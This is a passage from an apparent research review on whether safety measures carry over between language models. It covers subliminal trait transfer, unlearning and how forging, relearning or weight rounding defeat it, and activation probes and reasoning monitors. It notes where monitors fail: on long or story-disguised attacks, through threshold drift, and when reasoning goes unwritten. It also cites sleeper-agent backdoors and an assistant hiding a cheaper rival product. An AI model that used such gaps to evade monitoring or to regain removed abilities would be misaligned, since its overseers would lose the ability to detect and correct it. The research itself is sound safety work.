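Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain, so Cloud and colleagues' finding is not an absolute rule, but transfer was usually far weaker between different models. The medians overstate the effect because they leave out the runs that did not beat the controls. A few runs had much larger effects, including a gain of 61 points between models with different starting weights and data order. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that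 also made the students worse at ordinary language.

Matching starting weights mattered less in OLMo, the other model family that Tang and colleagues tested. The median gain was 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 when only the starting weights matched and 3.4 when only the training text did. The study also shows that researchers can easily be wrong about what two models share. Some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues had to train replacements.

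Part of the signal was simple enough to pass between models. One test replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These scrambled lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

The advantage of a shared model also disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Much of it passed through the probabilities of animal names, which the student could learn from even though no animals appeared in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the training signal. Some of the preference still passed between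 copies of the same model, but almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the larger one. This suggests that a preference can pass in two ways, one that relies on tokens with the same meaning in both models and one that relies on details of the weights.

A trait may not have the same functional role in the student as it had in the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed either to love cats or to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the two groups of students named cats in 42 and 39 per cent of their answers, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The students had picked up the topic of cats but mostly not the teacher's attitude to them. For some other traits, such as the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude made a large difference.

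Subliminal learning therefore supports multiple realizability, since a preference for owls can exist in models with different weights and architectures, and researchers can test for it in the same way in each. Its use is limited, though, because the effect of a dataset on that preference depends heavily on the weights of the model trained on it. Showing that a dataset leaves one model's behaviour unchanged is limited evidence about a second model, even one that currently gives the same answers. It would help to know whether the second model shares its starting weights with the model that generated the data, although different starting weights would not rule out a problem.

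### Which parts recur

Parts that get frequent use in training recur most reliably, including the attention patterns of early layers, common features, and predictions of common words. Broad structure also recurs more reliably than fine detail. Retrained models tend to share the overall arrangement of the residual stream and which items are close together, but middle-layer heads, rare features, and the exact directions within a region vary much more. The accidental associations behind subliminal learning are the least likely to recur, unless the models share their starting weights.

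This pattern fits weak universality better than strong universality. A mechanism for deceiving users might operate only in rare situations, which would put it among the parts that vary most. Overseers should not assume that it will reappear in the same form just because features for common topics do.

Auditors can estimate which features are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues built a predictor from six measurements of a single SAE, and it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To their surprise, the most predictive measurement was how tightly a feature's direction was packed among others. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The predictor, trained on a small Pythia model, scored 0.77 on GPT-2 small after an adjustment for the scale of the measurements. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often,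 and built a new dictionary from them. After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

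## Unlearning: when has something been removed?

Developers make models unlearn things mainly for privacy or safety. In a privacy case, a person asks a company to delete their photographs, and the company has to remove the photographs' effect on its face-recognition model. In a safety case, a developer wants a model to lose an ability, such as writing malware, wherever the ability came from. Either aim can succeed while the other fails. A face-recognition model with no trace of one person's photographs can still recognize faces. A language model trained without the Harry Potter novels may still answer questions about them if its training data included a fan wiki.

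Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that unlearning for privacy and unlearning for safety also use data differently. For privacy, every training example is either to be forgotten or to be kept, and the ideal result is a model trained only on the examples to be kept. For safety, developers collect some examples of the unwanted ability and some of the abilities worth keeping, and these need not come from the original training data.

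### The standard definition for data

For the first aim, the usual standard is the oracle model. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, turn this into an exact definition for a training procedure A that involves chance. Let w be a model trained on all the data, D_f the data to forget and D_r the rest. An unlearning method M is exact if

M(w, D_f) ~ A(D_r)

In words, M must produce each possible model with the same probability as training on D_r alone would.

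The definition compares probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a method meets it by looking at one model. Suppose retraining without the photographs gives model P half the time and model Q the other half. A method that always returns P does not meet the definition, even though retraining could also produce P.

The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch, which usually costs too much for a large model. A cheaper method divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it.

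Approximate methods aim for a result close to a retrained model. Xue and colleagues divide them into those that approximate its weights and those that approximate its behaviour. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, take the second approach, aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten text. Their method lowers the score of each token in that text relative to the highest-scoring alternatives, and stops once the original token no longer dominates at enough positions. If the model gives the original token a probability of at most 0.5 at 90 of a passage's 100 positions, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most 0.5^90, or less than one in a billion billion billion. This is a strong guarantee against copying, but it doesn't rule out a paraphrase or show that a retrained model would behave the same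 way.

### Why weights cannot show that data was forgotten

Approximating the weights has a more basic problem, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) set out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They consider a developer who wants to claim that a model has unlearned an example without changing the model at all. The argument has five steps:

1. At each training step, the weights change by an amount that depends on the average gradient over a small batch of examples.
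2. Different batches can have the same average. For a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 2 and 6 and a batch with gradients of 3 and 5 both average 4, so they change the weight by the same amount.
3. The developer has a record of training that lists the batch used at each step and the weights that resulted. In this record, the developer can replace every batch that contains the deleted example with a different batch that would have had almost the same effect.
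4. The altered record describes a plausible way to reach exactly the same final weights without the deleted example.
5. By a definition based on weights, the model has therefore both learned from the example and never seen it.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare it to building a castle from bricks that belong to several friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder paints a spare brick to look like it, hands over the spare and leaves the castle unchanged.

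The substitute batch only has to match approximately, because anyone who checks a training record must tolerate some error. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Larger batches also make substitution easier. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² measures how much the effect of a single example varies, the chance that a batch's effect differs from the expected one by ε or more is at most

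σ² / (bε²)

Making a batch ten times larger therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. When batches are large enough, nearly all of them have almost the same effect, so a substitute is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for two datasets drawn at random from the same source, the probability that each can forge the other approaches 1 as the batches grow.

They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They chose training steps that had used a particular image, drew random batches without it and kept the batch whose effect was closest to the original's. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about one part in a million. When they used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below 0.0001. They did not forge the record of a large model, and they accept that a stricter check might catch this version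 of the attack.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. An auditor can check only whether the developer used a particular procedure, and the developer has to provide the evidence. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let a developer prove what data a calculation used.

Weights can still provide some evidence that a record's influence remains. If a model recites someone's medical record word for word, the record probably still influences it, because ordinary training without the record would almost never produce that recitation. The argument is only that no set of weights can prove the record had no influence, because training that included the record could have produced the same weights. The same is true of activations and outputs, since the weights determine both.

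Forging reverses the usual picture of multiple realizability, because one set of weights can have many training histories. The privacy question is about which history occurred, just as whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, however good the copy. A requirement can therefore apply to the training procedure as well as to weights, representations or functional roles.

### Whether the argument applies to capabilities

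A capability is a property of the model as it is now. If two models have identical weights and run in the same way, either both can help someone write malware or neither can, whatever data they were trained on. Forging a training record would not change how dangerous a model is. Capability removal could still be judged by a model's weights, representations or functional roles.

Knowing the procedure also doesn't establish that a capability is gone. A developer may prove that the training data contained no documents about malware, but the model could have learned to write it from ordinary programming texts. The procedure is useful evidence here, whereas for privacy it is the criterion for removal.

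### Methods that target outputs and activations

Lee and colleagues compare three common methods for removing a capability. Each continues to train the model on two sets of examples, one of the ability to forget and one of the abilities to retain, and minimizes a sum of two terms:

- Gradient difference minimizes −L_forget + L_retain, where each L is the usual loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It makes predictions worse on the forget examples and keeps them good on the others.
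- Entropy maximization minimizes L_uniform + L_retain. The first term is smallest when the model gives every possible token the same probability on the forget examples, so that its output contains no information.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) minimizes L_misdirect + L_preserve. The first term pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction on the forget examples. The second keeps activations close to their original values on the retain examples.

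All three methods change the weights, but the first two aim at the outputs and the third aims at the representations. (Amnesiac machine learning, one of the methods that Thudi and colleagues criticize, works on the weights directly. It records how much each batch changed them, then subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted data. But later batches acted on weights that the deleted data had already altered, so some of its influence can remain.)

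The methods differ even in the outputs they produce. Lee and colleagues used them to try to remove Korean from a small model that knew English and Korean. Entropy maximization raised the model's loss on Korean text from about 3.5 to about 12, close to the 12.5 that comes from guessing evenly among the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens. Gradient difference raised it to more than 30, far worse than guessing. To predict Korean that badly, the model probably has to recognize Korean text and give the correct next token a very low probability, which suggests that it still has some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

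### A model that behaves like an oracle but relearns faster

Lee and colleagues tested whether better methods could solve this problem by making the outputs indistinguishable from those of an oracle model. They gave the idea its most favourable test by training an actual oracle and copying its outputs.

They used two tasks. For the language task, they trained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle with the same architecture on the English half alone. For the arithmetic task, they used models with 300 million parameters. They trained the original model on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, along with some English text, and the oracle on data without multiplication or division.

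On each task, they then trained two students to match the oracle's output probabilities. One started from the original model, which had the unwanted ability, and the other from random weights. The KL divergence between each student and the oracle fell close to zero on data containing both wanted and unwanted material, so by this measure unlearning had succeeded almost perfectly in both.

Finally, Lee and colleagues measured how quickly the unwanted ability came back when they trained the students and the oracle on it for 500 steps. They repeated the test at ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that started from the original model relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the oracle's speed.

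This is the strongest evidence that matching behaviour is not enough. The students may not have been exact copies, since Nielsen and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence can hide differences in unlikely outputs. But the KL divergence had fallen close to zero for both students, so an overseer relying on it would have had no warning that one of them could quickly regain the ability. On the earlier grades of functional sameness, the students nearly matched in their outputs but not in their response to training.

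The experiment does not support a rule that an unlearned model must have the oracle's weights. The student that started from random weights had its own training run, so it almost certainly ended with different weights from the oracle, yet it passed the relearning test. Like the oracle, it was slow to regain the ability, a disposition that many different sets of weights can realize. A functional criterion can therefore handle this case if, like the earlier rule for released weights, it covers further training.

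### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers rarely have an oracle, because training one would mean retraining without the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with models unlearned by one of the three ordinary methods, and distilled each into a student with random starting weights. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as models retrained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues interpret this to mean that an unlearned model still has the ability but doesn't show it in its outputs, so a student trained only on those outputs doesn't acquire it.

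The quality of the student depends on the quality of its teacher. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where its model solved 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 per cent of the others. Entropy maximization produced a better teacher, which solved 80 and 1.3 per cent, and a more resistant student. The unwanted abilities mostly did not pass to the students on these tasks, but they might on others, because subliminal learning shows that outputs can carry information that isn't apparent in them.

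Distilling into a completely new model costs about as much as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights only partly and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + αβ × (random noise)

Here α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, the student starts from scratch. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the student, its damaged copy, has regained at least 95 per cent of its performance on the retained abilities or has gone through the pretraining data once.

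More damage slowed relearning, but repair then took more compute. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic models needed about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, which may be the larger saving, since perfect filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

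The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that UNDO works equally well on a large commercial model.

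### Edits that disappear when weights are rounded

A model can also regain what it had unlearned without any further training. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes less memory and runs faster. Suppose they round to multiples of 0.1. If an unlearning method changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding cancels the change, because both values become 0.4. An equal change from 0.44 to 0.46 survives, because 0.46 becomes 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, the chance that a small edit survives is roughly its size divided by the rounding step, which is one in five here.

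In real models, an edit's chance of surviving rounding can be far lower, because unlearning methods usually make small edits to protect the model's other abilities. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) examined a version of Llama-2 7B that had unlearned a set of news articles, and found that the average weight had changed by about 0.00003. Rounding to 4 bits allows only 16 values, which are 0.268 apart if a single step size applies to the whole model. An average edit then has about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving. *QUAIL* reports that more than 99.9 per cent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

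They also measured how closely each model's continuations of the articles matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 42 and the unlearned one 0. After rounding to 4 bits, the unlearned model scored 24, compared with 36 for a rounded copy of the original. Much of the forgotten text had come back, but not all. Virtually identical rounded models would have scored almost the same, so the calculation with a single step size probably overstates the problem.

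Several 2026 studies try to make edits that survive rounding. Mishra and Mehreen add a penalty that pushes the model's raw output scores at least a minimum distance from their original values. Their results give little support to this approach, since the versions they tested on the news articles scored between 24 and 37 after rounding. A likely reason is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output without moving any one weight across a rounding boundary.

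Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* by training adapters (small added matrices) and merging them into the model before rounding its weights. Adapters tolerate a higher learning rate, so the edits can be larger. The table shows one combination of methods on Llama-2 7B. The scores measure how well the model answers questions about the material it should have forgotten, so lower is better.

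| Material | Method | Before rounding | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter novels | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 23.6 |
| Harry Potter novels | Adapters | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News articles | Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.1 | 53.2 |
| News articles | Adapters | 60.1 | 53.7 |

For the novels, the adapters removed the knowledge completely and preserved more of the material to be retained. For the news articles, neither method removed much compared with a rounded model that had unlearned nothing, which scored 55.1. The study also shows that rounding does not always undo unlearning, since even with ordinary fine-tuning the model did not go back to copying passages from the novels.

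Another way to get larger edits is to concentrate them in a few layers. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) choose layers whose weights strongly affect the forgotten material but have little effect on the rest. They measured a 1-billion-parameter model's memorization of a set of facts on a scale from 0 to 10. The score fell from 5.80 to 1.24 after unlearning, then rose to 2.04 with 8-bit rounding and 2.44 with 4-bit. An earlier method that also concentrates its edits had similar scores after rounding (2.06 and 2.42) but preserved less of the model's other knowledge. Ranjan and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of erasure.

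An auditor should test the rounded copy that people will use, because unlearning that succeeds at full precision may fail after rounding. Changed weights are poor evidence of removal. Mishra and Mehreen found that nearly a fifth of the weights they examined had changed, but most of the changes were so small that rounding erased them.

### Filtering the data before training

Instead of removing a capability, developers can try to keep the model from learning it by filtering the relevant material out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. If the filter is perfect, the result is an oracle model by construction.

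*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the filtering of pretraining data on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Barez and colleagues report that its filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about biological threats. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result less favourably, saying that training of about that length was enough to recover the lost performance and would cost less than 100 dollars. Filtering still lasted far longer than unlearning after pretraining had.

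Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The cost of restoring the lost performance also grew, but was only about $80 for the largest model.

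Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. For their largest models, it made learning about medicine take 7,000 times as much compute.

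In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* went further by adding active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, and at regular intervals during pretraining they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to predict it as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

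| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

In the larger model, relearning was about 20 times as slow with suppression as with document filtering alone, while RMU after pretraining added little. Suppression's advantage also grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain the larger model. When Glarou and Jaggi extended the medical training, the model ended up performing about as well on medical questions as it did with token filtering. Suppression also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep.

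These results show that an oracle model is not always the right standard for safety. An oracle has never seen the dangerous material but may still learn it quickly, and a model that actively suppresses the material can be harder to retrain than the oracle. A developer who claims to have removed a capability should therefore say how much further training the claim covers and how well the model performs afterward. Saying only that the model does no better than an oracle would be incomplete if the oracle could gain the ability for 80 dollars.

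For privacy, the last two methods rank in the opposite order. Suppression uses the unwanted documents during training, so they influence the final weights. If they were patients' records that the developer had promised to delete, the model would fail the standard definition, however little medicine it knew. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would meet the definition exactly, even if it could later learn the same medical facts from a textbook.

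## Monitoring: does a detector built on one network work on another?

A developer who can't show that a dangerous ability is gone can still watch for signs that the model is using it. Monitors that read activations need little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. But the settings of such a monitor refer to particular activations in a particular network. A developer who replaces the model needs to know whether the old monitor still works and, if not, which parts of it are worth keeping.

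### How a linear probe works

Building a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Collect examples and label them, for instance as harmful or harmless requests.
2. Run each example through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. Fit a direction w and a threshold b, so that the weighted sum w·h is above b for the harmful examples and below it for the others, with as few mistakes as possible.
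4. When the model is in use, sound an alarm whenever w·h exceeds b.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" For Llama-3.1-8B, h was a list of 4,096 numbers, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

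The detector's direction, threshold and layer are specific to one network, and even a network with identical outputs could have a different hidden layer. The labelled examples and the property they define do not depend on the network.

Suppose a layer has two nodes, which hold (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 2 reads only the first node and separates the two kinds perfectly. It could fare differently on three later models:

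- In the first, harmful requests give (3, 2). The direction from harmless to harmful has rotated by about 27 degrees, but the first node holds the same values as before, so the probe still works.
- In the second, harmful requests give (5, 1) and harmless ones (3, 1). Harmful requests still score higher, but every score exceeds 2, so the alarm sounds for everything.
- In the third, the two nodes have swapped places, so harmful requests give (1, 3). Both kinds of request score 1, and the alarm never sounds.

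Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it would be 1 for both of the first two models, even though the probe is useless on the second until someone resets b.

A good probe score also does not prove that training put the information in the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early paper on probing, found that the random features of an untrained network reduced a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 per cent.

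### How well probes detect misuse

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of prompts. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The table compares two of their probes with a language model that reads the prompt.

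| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Improved probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged the score over every token. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, and a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the request. The improved probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. A probe can therefore stop working on an unchanged model when users start pasting in longer documents.

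The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Sending the 8 per cent of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A more elaborate probe can do better than a language model on some tasks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation, built for Reflection AI's model Beam. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in long sessions, and the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 per cent. The probe had learned from over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage, so the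 result doesn't show that activations contain more information than the text. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Tsatsos compared the probes with text more directly, by training a simple classifier on the characters in the prompts. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on the original prompts, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from another source, it reached 0.64 and the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

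### From a model to its fine-tuned versions

The smallest change between models that a probe can be tested on is fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them, unchanged, to two fine-tuned successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

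The direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the original prompts and −0.015 to +0.053 on the new ones. The size of the rotation was a poor guide to the change in AUC, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to w, as in the first case above, where it doesn't affect the probe's output.

The thresholds transferred less well. At the same setting, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models. An overseer who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase in false alarms. The reasoning models kept the base model's architecture and started from its weights, so the result provides little evidence about distillation into a new network. In the experiment on bird pictures, a new student network lost almost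 all the information a probe could read from its teacher.

Transfer can be worse in the other direction, from chat models to base models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) applied probes trained on chat models to their base models, and the AUC was about 0.70 to 0.72, compared with at least 0.97 on the training distribution. The paper's explanation is that the signal partly exists in the base model and safety training amplifies it. If so, a probe trained on a chat model may rely on something that a developer could recreate only by repeating the same safety training.

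How well a detector transfers also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes partway through a model's training to predict its benchmark performance. One type still scored about 0.75 on the finished model, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

These results are limited because all these models share a base model with the one the probe came from. Tsatsos recounts a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. A direction that detected one sleeper agent also worked on others with different hidden goals if they had the same base model, but it did not work across base models.

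Fine-tuned copies of one model inherit its representations and the arbitrary order and orientation of its nodes. If several copies become misaligned along similar directions, the similarity may come from this inheritance rather than from anything general about misalignment. Comparing these copies is like comparing pain in several people, rather than in a person and an octopus as in Putnam's example.

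### Between separately trained models

Models trained from different seeds don't share starting weights. If two such models gave exactly the same outputs, their final layers would differ only by a linear map, plus a constant shift in some cases. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show how to transfer a probe between models related by such a map. If g turns the old activations into the new ones, the new probe undoes g and then applies the old probe. For example, in the reflected copy of network P, the detector that fired above 12 becomes one that fires below 12.

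That guarantee covers only the final layer of models with identical outputs. Many probes read a middle layer, where individual attention heads vary most between seeds. A detector can probably be rebuilt there, because the residual stream as a whole recurs fairly reliably across seeds, but nothing guarantees that the old w still points in the right direction.

The old direction is no use between model families. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* trained probes on four families and found that their directions were almost at right angles, with cosines below 0.02 in size, although every probe worked well on its own model. This is not strong evidence that the families represent harm differently, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size. Networks that represented harm in the same way but numbered their nodes differently would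 give the same result.

To tell these cases apart, researchers fit a map between the two models and check whether the probe works after translation. Lee and Kondor ran the same unlabelled text through Qwen-7B and several other models, then fitted a linear map between the directions that 11 probes could read. The table gives the AUC of five of the probes before and after translation.

| Property | Qwen-7B (original) | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
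|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Four of the five probes kept most of their accuracy in a different model family, which is good evidence that the models share more than their raw coordinates suggest. The fifth, which detects the property an attacker is most likely to exhibit, did not. Nobody could have predicted this from the other four rows or from the probe's excellent score on Qwen.

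Other maps have been less successful. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models. A probe for false answers to trivia questions scored only 0.66 to 0.69 after translation, which was still better than earlier methods. The maps worked best when they rebuilt each layer from several layers of the other model, so a monitoring rule written for "layer 20" of one model may not correspond to any single layer of another. Each ordered pair also needed its own map.

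Directions that change a model's behaviour can transfer between models in a similar way. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call software tools. They fitted maps from smaller to larger models using only harmless inputs, then used the maps to transfer a direction linked to harmful tool use. In one case, a 14-billion-parameter model refused to screen out job applicants from state schools and poor neighbourhoods, but it proposed the discriminatory filter when the researchers added a direction from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family to its activations. The researchers still had to choose the layer and strength separately for each larger model. For one pair, the best layer was 26 of 32 in the smaller model and 78 of 80 in the larger one.

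The evidence on deception is the weakest. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) avoided fitting a map by describing each activation as a list of 48 numbers, its similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which can be compared across models. Probes for instructed lies had a mean AUC of 0.93 across three families of small models, but the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUC for transfer between two families was still 0.87 to 0.90, while one transfer to the third family fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that the probe almost always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Nyoma could not tell whether length had caused the original success or the padding had caused the failure.

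Fitting a map requires access to both models' activations. An overseer with that access and the original labelled examples could train a new probe instead, so maps are most useful when the labels are scarce or too dangerous to share.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read this text for signs of trouble. This kind of monitor doesn't rely on a particular layer, a direction in the network's activations, or a map between two networks' representations. The same monitor can therefore work on a transformer and on a quite different architecture without modification, as long as both reason in readable text.

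Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Suppose a shopping assistant earns a commission on one brand. It might write in its reasoning that a rival product is cheaper and that it will hide this, then recommend the brand that pays it as the best value. A monitor reading that reasoning could catch the plan. If the assistant made the same comparison in its activations, the transcript would contain only the recommendation. The deception would have the same functional role in both cases, but the monitor would detect it only when it was realized in text. Written reasoning is therefore another substrate, which many current models happen to share.

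*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this kind of monitoring can fail. The text may leave out the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. A better monitor can fix only the last problem. The paper reports that a model can be trained to make its reasoning easier to monitor, but it is not yet clear how well the gains survive further training. It also warns that recent models can do more without writing anything down.

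*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends testing that ability by measuring which dangerous tasks a model can do when it can't write out its reasoning. Clean reasoning is fairly good evidence that a model isn't attempting a task if the model fails at that task without written steps, but much weaker evidence if it succeeds. The roadmap also suggests training another model to translate reasoning that people can't read, but the translator would be tied to its network much as a probe is.

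### Two ways to write a monitoring requirement

An overseer could write a rule that requires a particular probe and specifies w, b and the layer. The rule could instead require detecting a particular property at a specified error rate, with the detector rebuilt for each model.

The first rule takes almost no work to follow until the architecture changes. The second requires new work for every model, though often not much, because the labelled examples can be reused. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits its probes on the same labelled pairs after each model update. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on other models' sessions, by feeding the recorded text through Beam. But training on very long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones. Running a probe on live traffic also requires writing code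 for each architecture, according to *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software to reduce that work.

Examples are also harder to reuse across models for deception than for misuse. A request for malware is the same whichever model reads it, but a model that reads another model's lie isn't lying, so its activations may lack what the probe is meant to find. There is some evidence that replayed text can work when the model stays the same. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors using only a reformatted replay came within 0.014 AUC of monitors using the original computation. The experiment did not replay one model's answers through another.

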